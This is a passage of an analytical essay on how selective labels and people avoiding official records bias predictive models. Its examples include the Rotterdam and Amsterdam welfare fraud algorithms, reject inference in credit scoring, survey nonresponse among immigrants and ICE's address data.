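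A compromise is to assume that such hidden reasons mattered only up to some limit, as in the "half to twice as often" row. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed methods of this kind and tried them on records from a large Australian bank, where changing the assumed limit noticeably changed the predicted default risks. The limit has to come from outside the data, because nothing about the 200 can show whether a factor of two is too large or too small.

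A predictive model needs a breach rate for each kind of claimant, which is harder to estimate than one overall rate. If the agency has never investigated anyone over 60 with complete paperwork, the breach rate for that group could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even if the file contains everything the caseworkers knew. Those corrections typically give extra weight to investigated people who resemble the uninvestigated, which doesn't help if there are no such people. They propose using the caseworkers' decisions as labels in cases where the caseworkers consistently agree. That seems sensible if the caseworkers are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it.

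Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use disagreement between decision-makers, in a method called contraction. In a simplified benefits example, an agency assigns cases at random, and caseworker A investigates 40 of every 100 claimants while caseworker B investigates 20. An analyst takes A's 40, keeps the 20 that the model scores highest, and counts the breaches. If those 20 contain more breaches than B's 20, the model chooses better than B does. The analyst doesn't have to guess missing outcomes, but the method covers only people whom A was willing to investigate.

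### Rotterdam: a model trained on past investigations

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people, who must report changes in their finances and living situation. Between 2017 and 2021 the city ranked them with a fraud model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, and in an average year it investigated about 1,000 of those at the top. Some got a document check, while others got home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and its training data, and published its findings in *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the source code of some charts.

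The model ran 315 facts about each person through 500 decision trees, each applying up to nine tests and trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The training data covered roughly 13,000 people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". According to Lighthouse Reports, "yes fraud" included unintentional breaches, so someone who forgot to report a new flatmate got the same label as someone who hid a salary.

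The city investigated some people at random and others because of anonymous tips. It also ran theme investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and added cases picked by earlier versions of the model to the training data. About half the people in the training data were labelled as fraud cases, compared with about 21 percent of those checked at random.

Mixing these sources can create a pattern where there is none. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but the city finds most of its women through tips and most of its men through theme investigations. If tips are right half the time and theme investigations a fifth of the time, about 50 of every 100 investigated women will be labeled as fraud, compared with about 20 of every 100 investigated men. The model will then rate women as two and a half times as risky as men. Lighthouse Reports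 describes this mechanism as hypothetical because it did not know how the city had found each group.

Rotterdam's training data included only 52 people under 27, while representative data would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, nearly three times as important as the next, and the model gave younger people higher scores. Its scores for people in their early twenties were based on those 52 cases or on extrapolation from older people.

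Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions of claimants, including comments on their appearance, self-esteem or ability to influence others. The model used these comments to estimate the risk of fraud. People with weak Dutch tended to get fewer comments in fields such as "attitude". For one invented profile of a migrant worker, the missing comments raised the risk score slightly.

To find out how much a characteristic mattered, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, made everyone a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be classed as high-risk. In the same test for language, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be classed as high-risk as people with strong Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be classed as high-risk as a person with the opposite characteristics.

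These tests show how the model responded to each characteristic, but not whether the response was mistaken. Lighthouse Reports could not compare error rates between groups because it did not have the fraud labels. People who read little Dutch may break reporting rules more often, because the forms are in Dutch and the label counts honest mistakes. In that case the model was partly predicting who struggles with paperwork, which is a better reason to offer someone help than to investigate them.

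Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. If the baseline was the 21 percent breach rate from the random checks, about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy curve, called the result "essentially random guessing". That slightly overstates the problem, since the model would find about 11 more breaches per 100 investigations than random selection, but this is a small gain for a model with 315 inputs.

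Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model over-selected certain groups, but nobody ran it. The city later found bias through similar internal tests, changed the list of inputs four times and suspended the model in 2021.

An independent committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit then reviewed the inputs one at a time. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, report that it rejected gender, postcode, literacy, assertiveness and professional appearance, and accepted missed appointments and age. The committee judged whether it is proper to use a variable at all, not whether a city has the data to use it well. The difference is clearest for age, since Rotterdam's training data included almost no young people. The committee also advised cities to include cases chosen by experts and cases chosen at random.

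### Amsterdam: a model that copied the first screening

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid the faults that had discredited earlier Dutch models. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more errors among those it did investigate. Every welfare application went to a caseworker, who passed suspicious ones to investigators. Smart Check was supposed to take over that first screening.

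Smart Check used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

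The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Smart Check was trained on data from 3,400 past investigations. The label, "investigation-worthy", was a staff judgement that the city admitted was open to interpretation. The city's claim that Smart Check was accurate therefore meant largely that the model agreed with city staff.

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model performed worse for foreigners than for Dutch citizens on most measures, but not all. Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's results for each group and published those for the original model.

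| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures also imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in these data, and 60 percent of the others, were labelled "investigation-worthy". That gap could come from real differences in how often applications contained errors, from staff who were quicker to suspect foreigners, or from both.

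To remedy this, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose staff had marked 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones as worth investigating. A developer can count each marked non-Western case as 5/6 of a case and each marked Western case as 5/4, which makes both totals 50. The developer then weights unmarked non-Western cases by 5/4 and unmarked Western ones by 5/6, so nationality no longer predicts the label. But the weights remove the gap whatever caused it, and the labels don't show whether the cause was prejudice or real errors.

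After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost equal rates. But it became even more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a group the city had not included in its checks. In internal tests, it was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. Several outside bodies approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

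In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right.

The extra investigations happened because more than half the training cases carried the label, while staff flagged only about 7 percent of real claimants, so the model's scores were too high. If 7 percent is close to the true share, and the training cases were otherwise typical, an applicant who scored exactly 0.56 had about a 9 percent chance of deserving investigation. A higher cut-off would have fixed this. Rotterdam avoided the problem by ranking people and investigating those at the top of the list, so inflated scores did not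 change whom it investigated.

Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Part of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the men, a gap as large as 22 percent would occur roughly one time in thirteen even if the model treated men and women alike. The new pattern also resembled the errors of the city's human caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. City employees decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong, so some of the reversal could reflect their judgements. An applicant whom neither the model nor the staff suspected would count as a correct decision, whether or not suspicion was warranted.

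In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that contained enormous bias. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured biases in their decisions too.

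Rotterdam had better data than Amsterdam on how many people break the rules. Its random checks found a rate of 21 percent, which didn't depend on anyone's suspicion. It could also have scored the people in those checks and counted the breaches among those with low scores, which would have shown how many cases the model missed. Instead the city mixed the random cases into the same training data as the tips and theme investigations. Amsterdam seems to have had no equivalent checks. Its 7 percent measures how often staff were suspicious, and the rate of breaches among people they investigated is a poor guide to the rate among everyone else. But Amsterdam did measure its staff's errors for each group, so it could at least tell whether the model was less fair than the people it would replace.

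### Lenders and the people they turned down

Fraud investigators see outcomes only for people who looked bad, whereas lenders see them only for people who looked good. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications to the American lending platform LendingClub from 2012. The platform issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected the other applications. Without assumptions, the share of applicants who would have defaulted lies between 2 and 89 percent. Assuming that rejected applicants were at least as risky as accepted ones raises the lower bound to 16 percent but leaves the upper bound unchanged, so the assumption helps much less here than it did for the benefits agency.

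Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means assigning guessed outcomes to rejected applicants and training the model on them too. The crudest version labels every rejected applicant a defaulter. Another, called parcelling, sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assigns defaults at random within each band. If accepted borrowers in a band default 10 percent of the time, the lender might guess that rejected applicants in the same band would default 15 percent of the time.

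Testing these methods properly requires data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from the micro-lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random. The paper reports each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also reports what share of the loans each model approved would be bad if the lender accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants.

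| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve credit models, and the crudest version did serious harm. Their own method labels only a selected subset of rejected applicants, and most of its gain came from filtering out the others. It prevented fewer than 2 bad loans in every 100 approved.

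The gains are small because most of these methods extrapolate from people who got loans and add no new information about people who didn't. Extrapolation can work if the lender applied a fixed formula to recorded inputs, as Monedo's automated system largely did, because the missing-at-random assumption is then plausible. It fails if a loan officer overrode the formula for unrecorded reasons.

Another possible solution is a shadow variable, a recorded fact that predicts default but had no separate influence on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger dataset, and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was inevitable, because a lender looking for predictors of default will use the good ones in its decisions, which disqualifies them.

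### People with little credit history

Accepted applicants aren't equally predictable either. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million Americans to measure how well a widely used score predicted default among mortgage applicants. To fill in the missing outcomes, they counted applicants who failed to get a mortgage as defaulting if they later fell 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan. This proxy is imperfect, since people may pay their mortgage before their credit card, but the two kinds of default were highly correlated among approved applicants.

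The score's AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Much of the difference came from thin files, meaning credit reports with few accounts or a short history. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

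Blattner and Nelson then tested whether a better model would help. They trained models on 364,979 applicants, some with 219 variables, and tried fitting a separate model for each group and giving minority and low-income applicants more weight. Neither did much to close the gap. Differences in the files, such as their length, past defaults and types of loan, explained roughly half of it. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often miss, did not reduce it.

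Noise of this kind hurts reliable borrowers even if it is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. A sensible lender who knows that a score is noisy relies more on the average for the applicant's group. If *h* is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its error) and *h*₀ is the precision of the lender's prior knowledge about the group, the best estimate is

(*h*₀ × group average + *h* × score) / (*h*₀ + *h*)

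Suppose an applicant scores 70, the group average is 50, and the lender accepts estimates of 58 or more. If *h* equals *h*₀, the estimate is 60 and the applicant gets the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for others. That much extra noise lowers *h* enough that the same score gives an estimate of about 53, and the lender turns the applicant down without any prejudice or arithmetic error.

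In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that the noise follows a bell curve, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. The noise also tends to persist, because an applicant who doesn't get a mortgage has no mortgage payments to report, so the file stays thin and the next score is noisy too.

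## Evasion: people who leave the record

People who evade the record by never applying leave no file, unlike the welfare claimants Rotterdam never investigated and the loan applicants LendingClub rejected. An agency can't count these evaders from its own records, so most estimates of evasion compare those records with a source that the same people had less reason to avoid.

### System avoidance

Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, named this behaviour system avoidance, the practice of "avoiding institutions that keep formal records" because those records could help the authorities find or punish someone. Hospitals, banks, schools and employers ask for identification and keep files that the police may be able to search. Churches and volunteer groups mostly don't. If contact with the police makes people wary of records, we would expect them to avoid hospitals and banks but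 not churches. If people who get arrested are simply less inclined to join things, we would expect them to avoid both.

Brayne tested this with a long-running American survey that had asked 15,170 people aged 18 to 26 about their contact with the police and use of institutions. About a fifth had at least been stopped by the police. She matched people who had been arrested, convicted or jailed with people who had not but looked equally likely to have been, given their background and their own reports of theft, drug use, violence and gang membership.

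| | Arrested, convicted or jailed | Matched comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Went without medical care they thought they needed | 32.1% | 28.2% |
| Had no bank account | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Were neither in school nor working | 15.7% | 12.6% |
| Did no volunteer work | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| Took no part in religious groups | 83.7% | 81.8% |

The gaps for medical care, banking, and school or work were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Brayne also followed the same people over time, which controls for fixed differences in character. Those who went from no contact to an arrest, conviction or jail term had 48 percent higher odds of going without needed care. In a second survey, people who went through the same change had 90 percent higher odds of losing a bank account.

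The main rival explanation is that institutions shut these people out. Many employers reject applicants with criminal records, so the gap in school and work is weak evidence of avoidance. Medical care is better evidence, because doctors can't turn patients away over an arrest. People whom the police had only stopped and questioned, and who therefore had no criminal record, still had 33 percent higher odds of going without care. But they were no less likely than others to have a bank account, which weakens the case for avoidance. Brayne infers the motive from the overall pattern, which I think supports some avoidance but doesn't show how much of each gap it explains. Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, used the same survey and found that avoidance was not specific to men of colour, although the original theory had suggested it was.

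People may stay away even if no agency is sharing their data. Brayne cites a study of welfare recipients who avoided banks because they feared caseworkers would see their transactions, even in states that did not ask for recent bank records. Sometimes the fear is well founded. Under Operation Talon, food stamp offices phoned people with outstanding warrants, told them there was a problem with their benefits or that they were due a bonus, and had sheriff's officers waiting when they arrived. The programme led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006, but nobody counted the eligible people who heard about it and never applied.

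### Do people stop calling the police?

In a simulation of Bogotá, unequal reporting by victims was enough to send police patrols to the wrong districts. Researchers have argued for a decade about the separate question of whether fear of the police or anger at them lowers reporting.

The argument started with Milwaukee, where the local press reported in February 2005 that police officers had beaten a Black man named Frank Jude. In 2016 Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk estimated that the story reduced calls to 911, the American emergency number, by about 22,200 over more than a year. Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, showed that this result depended on one unusual week, the 47th after the story and the last in the data. The original model fitted a curve to the weeks after the story, and an extreme value at the end can change the whole curve. Zoorob found no significant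 effect without that week. The raw number of calls was also stable around the time of the story.

Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, replied that calls should have risen rather than stayed stable, because crime in Milwaukee is lowest in February and rises as the weather warms. After dropping the unusual week and controlling for temperature, they found that calls fell below the expected level and recovered within a few months. They describe this as highly consistent with their original findings, though the effect is much shorter than the one they first reported.

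The two sides roughly agree on how many calls came in but disagree about how many should have. The expected number depends on how much crime there was, which can't be determined from call counts alone.

*Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2024) uses street microphones that detect gunfire in 13 American cities to measure crime without relying on people to call 911. It divides the number of 911 calls by the number of detected shots. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, detected shots more than doubled, calls fell by nearly a quarter, and the ratio fell by over half.

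The ratio of calls to shots can fall even if everyone reports exactly as before. The data contain 12.1 million calls and 55,523 shots, or about 218 calls per shot, so nearly all the calls were about something else. If shootings double while burglaries and car crashes stay level, the ratio roughly halves. Ang and colleagues partly address this problem. The total number of calls fell, and calls about gunfire also fell after rising for four weeks during the protests. In a national survey, crime victims who had not gone to the police became more likely to give mistrust or fear of harassment as the reason. I think reporting fell, but probably by less than the ratio did.

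The clearest evidence concerns immigration enforcement. From 2008 a federal programme called Secure Communities sent the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail to the immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times, largely for technical reasons, so *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) could compare counties that had joined with those that had not yet, using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police.

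Before the programme, 33 percent of Hispanic victims reported the crime. Afterwards the share fell by 9 percentage points, while the rate at which Hispanic people became victims rose by 16 percent. Reporting by other victims did not change. Because these changes had opposite effects on the number of reported crimes, the study found no change in that number. Earlier studies that relied on police files had concluded that the programme did not affect crime, and a model trained on those files would have learned the same thing.

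Gonçalves and colleagues argue that lower reporting caused most of the extra crime because offenders faced less risk of arrest. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), the latest version of the study, estimates that a 10 percent fall in reporting raises offending by 7.9 percent. The 2024 draft implied about 5 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The victim survey is also run by the government, so frightened people could avoid it. The researchers checked whether people dropping out or misstating their ethnicity could explain the results, and the results held.

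Narrower enforcement can apparently increase reporting. Ang and colleagues cite research in Dallas, where Hispanic residents reported more crime after immigration officers began to concentrate on violent offenders.

News reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that something similar to the Secure Communities effect has returned, but they mostly rely on raw counts. The Inquirer (2026), a Philadelphia newspaper, reported that 911 calls using an interpreter fell by 12.4 percent, or 781 calls, between 2024 and 2025 in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. According to Firehouse's *9-1-1 Calls in Chicago Drop with Boost in ICE Patrols* (2025), calls from Little Village, a largely Mexican American neighbourhood, fell by more than 21 percent in the two months after a surge of immigration officers. Neighbourhood leaders said many residents were afraid to call, but also that crime had dropped sharply, so the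 figure is ambiguous in the same way as the Milwaukee calls.

### What a little avoidance costs

Official files often cover so many people that a few missing ones seem harmless. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much harm they do to an average:

average in the record − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the record, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which measures how much people differ on it. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the record and having the trait. If chance alone decided who got into the record, ρ would be close to zero. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people behave, as long as the recorded values are true.

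A random sample of *m* people from a large population has an expected squared error of σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error shows how large a random sample the record is worth:

*m* ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Suppose the record covers half the population and the correlation is 0.01. Then *m* is 1 / 0.0001, or 10,000. Here *m* doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a file on 5 million people and a file on 150 million are each worth a random sample of about 10,000 people.

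Very little avoidance is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. The table below assumes that 10 percent of people have some trait, such as undeclared cash income, and that the record covers half the population.

| Share recorded, people with the trait | Share recorded, everyone else | Trait's share in the record | Correlation | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.5% | 50.2% | 9.7% | −0.01 | 10,000 |
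| 45% | 50.6% | 9% | −0.03 | 900 |
| 30% | 52.2% | 6% | −0.13 | 56 |

In the top row the error is only 0.3 percentage points, which many users could accept. But the file looks much more accurate than it is. With 100 million records, the usual formula for random error gives 0.003 points, a hundred times too small. In the bottom row the file is only as accurate as a random sample of 56 people, yet the usual formula still gives an error of a few thousandths of a point.

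Elections are one of the few settings where researchers can measure the correlation, because the votes are eventually counted. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a large 2016 survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, an estimate from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would have been about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 and found that 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of 19.

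Chooi then corrected the 2024 estimates using the average correlation from 2016, which cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias had hardly changed in eight years. The bias in coerced data is less stable, since news of a single sting at a benefits office could change the correlation within weeks. Undeclared income also has no equivalent of an election result against which to measure the bias. Surveys can recover part of the truth by using methods that conceal each person's answer to a sensitive question, if people agree to take part.

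*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's framework covers only the survey errors that come from who is in the sample, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. A survey that gets a level wrong may still track a trend. The objection is fair, and Meng also says that a dataset can be excellent for one question and useless for another. Meng's formula concerns averages, while many models only need to rank people. If avoidance were equally common among high-risk and low-risk people, a ranking could still be accurate even if the average were badly wrong.

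### Missing immigrants in the Current Population Survey

The US government calculates the unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. It keeps the answers confidential and uses them only for statistics, but some immigrants may be afraid to answer the survey's questions about birthplace and citizenship.

Between January and November 2025, the survey's estimate of the immigrant population aged 16 and over fell by 1.86 million, to 48.54 million. Immigration enforcement was much heavier in this period, so people might have left the country or stayed and stopped answering the survey.

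The St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025), by economists at a regional branch of the US central bank, argues that most of the fall came from people who stopped answering. The number of non-naturalised immigrants who responded fell by 16.6 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for native-born people and 5.6 percent for naturalised immigrants. Because this pattern alone fits either explanation, the economists also used payroll data from employers, who report how many people they employ whether or not those people answer surveys.

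Employers added 499,000 jobs over the period, or about 512,000 after adjusting to match how the household survey counts. The Congressional Budget Office had projected that the native-born population would grow by about 1 million. If 59 percent of them worked, the same share as in the whole native-born population, they would have filled 590,000 jobs, 78,000 more than the economy added. Immigrants must then have left 78,000 jobs. Since about 63.5 percent of immigrants work, that implies a net departure of about 123,000 people. The Federal Reserve's staff expected the job figures to be revised down to 187,000, which would raise the implied net departure to about 627,000. For the net departure to match the survey's 1.86 million, the number of jobs would have had to fall by about 590,000.

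The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, however. If the share of native-born adults with jobs had risen by a tenth of a percentage point, they would have filled about 226,000 more jobs, and the estimate of departures would be about 350,000 higher.

In *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, Camarota and Zeigler (2025) argue that the estimated fall of 2.2 million people of all ages by the summer was real. They work at the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. They point out that the fall appeared in every month after January, that job growth had slowed sharply, and that more workers were quitting in construction and in hotels and restaurants, where many immigrants work. They also estimate that a third of the missing immigrant workers were illegal immigrants working off the books. Employers' surveys wouldn't include such workers,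 so a payroll comparison could miss their departure.

Camarota and Zeigler's evidence from inside the survey is weaker. They found no jump in blank answers to the immigration questions, but that measure misses households that refuse the whole survey. They also found that the overall response rate stayed close to its long-run decline. But non-naturalised immigrants were only about 7 percent of respondents in January, so the additional 10-point drop among them would have reduced total responses by less than 1 percent. They note that by July the response rate was 0.6 percent below its earlier trend, which is about the dip to expect if immigrants were refusing.

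The two sides disagree about households new to the survey, where fear should show most clearly because they have no experience of the interviewers. The St. Louis Fed found that the extra drop among non-naturalised immigrants was much larger in a household's first four months than after it returned for a second round. Camarota and Zeigler saw no unusual drop among new households, but their data stopped in August, and they looked only at the first month and at all immigrants together. I find the St. Louis Fed's comparison more informative because it isolates the group with the most to fear. Probably a substantial number of people left the country and a larger number stopped answering. Camarota and Zeigler concede that they can't rule out the second possibility.

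Immigrants' avoidance of the survey also distorted its figures for native-born people. The survey weights its respondents to match fixed population totals by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, but not by birthplace, so when immigrants drop out of the sample, native-born respondents with the same traits get more weight. The survey reported 3.8 million more native-born adults in ten months, almost four times the projected growth, although fewer native-born people had answered it.

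### A randomised test of one frightening question

In the summer of 2019, the US Census Bureau sent a trial census form to 480,000 homes and randomly chose half of them to receive a version asking whether each person was a citizen. The overall response rate was half a percentage point lower among homes that received the question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

*Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response* (Brown and Heggeness, 2024) reanalysed the trial by linking each address to government records, which showed who lived there even if no one had answered. The effect was concentrated in households where someone had an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax agency issues to people who owe tax but can't get a Social Security number. Many of them are in the country illegally. The question lowered these households' response rate by about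 11 percent, from 27.5 percent to roughly 24 percent.

Only 2.4 percent of the homes in the trial had an ITIN holder, so their reaction moved the national response rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An analysis by neighbourhood also missed their reaction, because most people in neighbourhoods with many noncitizens are citizens. The totals alone would have made the question look harmless.

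Some households answered but left people out. Brown and Heggeness compared how many residents online respondents reported with how many they then described. The question widened this gap by 36 percent, though the gap was small to begin with. It also raised the share of people who abandoned the online form partway by 54 percent. If a household leaves out an uncle and his wages, its form still looks complete, but its recorded income is too low.

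Earlier surveys had predicted a much bigger reaction. In one, undocumented immigrants were 55 percentage points less likely to say they would take part in a census that asked about citizenship. People may overstate what they will do, but the trial may also have understated the effect. The linked records left out anyone with neither a Social Security number nor an ITIN, who may have had the most to fear, and during the trial the government abandoned its plan to put the question on the real census.

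The trial isolates the effect of one question, not of fear of the government. Among households that received the form without the question, 70.4 percent of those whose members were all US-born and non-Hispanic white responded, compared with 27.5 percent of those with an ITIN holder. Brown and Heggeness found that living conditions, such as crowded housing and frequent moves, explained part of that difference. Fear probably explains some of the rest, and removing the question would not bring back households that don't respond for that reason.

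### Tax records and immigration officers

ITIN holders file tax returns partly because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) long assured them that it would not share their details with immigration officers. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. That summer ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS verified 47,289, or 3.7 percent.

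The match rate doesn't show that 96 percent of either ICE's or the IRS's records are wrong. A match occurs only if the person filed a return, ICE sent enough correct detail to identify them, and the result passed whatever test the IRS applied. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people ICE asked about, 300 had filed, ICE sent usable details for 120 of those, and 37 of the 120 passed the test. The match rate would be 3.7 percent even if every address the IRS held was correct.

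A match doesn't prove that an address is right. If someone moved in 2023 and told neither agency, both agencies' records will match because they still list the old address. Measuring accuracy would mean checking who lives at a random sample of the addresses, both matched and unmatched.

The matching was also faulty. American law lets the IRS release an address for a criminal investigation only if the requesting agency supplies the taxpayer's name and address. In February 2026 an IRS official told a court that the IRS had released information on some people for whom ICE had supplied incomplete address data. The official estimated that they made up less than 5 percent of the roughly 47,000 people involved. But later that month Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, found about 42,695 unlawful disclosures.

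Kollar-Kotelly had suspended the sharing in November 2025, and in early February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the data. But that same month, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the sharing. Immigrants deciding whether to file that spring could not easily tell how safe their addresses were. Court orders also could not take back information that people believed officers had already seen.

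There is less evidence that people have stopped filing than that they have reason to. Tax preparers who serve immigrants have reported losing clients, but they see only their own clients, some of whom may have left the country, lost their jobs or switched preparers. National totals could also miss a large drop. Suppose 4 million of 160 million returns include an ITIN, and a fifth of those filers stop. The total would fall by half a percent, which an ordinary year's growth in the workforce could hide. A better test would compare ITIN returns with other returns from similar workers before and after April 2025, and separate people who stopped filing from people who left the country.

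If filing does fall, the data will first lose people whom the IRS had been recording fairly well. Brayne describes an earlier example from the 1990s, when the government linked child support records to public assistance records, and research suggested that some fathers left formal jobs for work off the books, so their wages no longer appeared in official records.

### ELITE and its confidence score

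ICE has a tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), built by the data company Palantir, that shows possible deportation targets on a map. The news site 404 Media described its user guide in January 2026. Officers can open a file on each person, with a "confidence score" out of 100 for their current address. The tool combines addresses from many sources, including the federal health department, whose data include Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The score reportedly depends on where an address came from and how recent it is.

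A score like this is calibrated if it matches how often the address is right, so that 80 of every 100 addresses scored 80 are correct. Nobody outside ICE and Palantir knows whether ELITE's scores are calibrated. It isn't public whether 80 is meant as a probability, whether anyone has checked the scores against the results of visits, or whether the errors are larger for some groups.

ICE could not easily use its own visits to check its address scores. An officer testifying in Oregon described going to places with many likely targets and skipping a lone address with a probability of around 10 percent. ICE would therefore learn little about low-scoring addresses, just as a welfare office learns little about claimants it never investigates. Even at high-scoring addresses, an unanswered door could mean that the address is wrong or that the person is hiding inside.

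Avoidance can also make scores inaccurate that were accurate at first. Suppose 1,000 addresses have a score of 80, and 800 of them are correct. Over the next year, a quarter of the people at those 800 addresses move and, fearing ICE, tell no agency, so only 600 addresses are still correct. If the score falls with age, it will eventually fall to 60, but at a rate its designers chose when people still reported their moves.

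People may already be leaving one of the programmes that supply the addresses. The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute studied a decline in enrolment in Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid. The trend for people covered by a recent expansion had diverged from the trend for other enrollees, and the institute found no administrative change that would explain this. But it said seasonal patterns, rising wages and a proposal to freeze coverage could have contributed.

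### What a model learns from the people who stay

Avoidance changes the relationship between the facts in a file and the outcome, even if nobody who remains behaves differently. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 claimants from immigrant families and 1,000 from other families, and 100 in each group misreport their income. The agency then starts sharing data with ICE, and some immigrant families withdraw.

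| Who withdraws | Immigrant families left | Misreporters among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 500 honest families with an undocumented relative | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 80 misreporters who fear an investigation | 920 | 20 | 2% |

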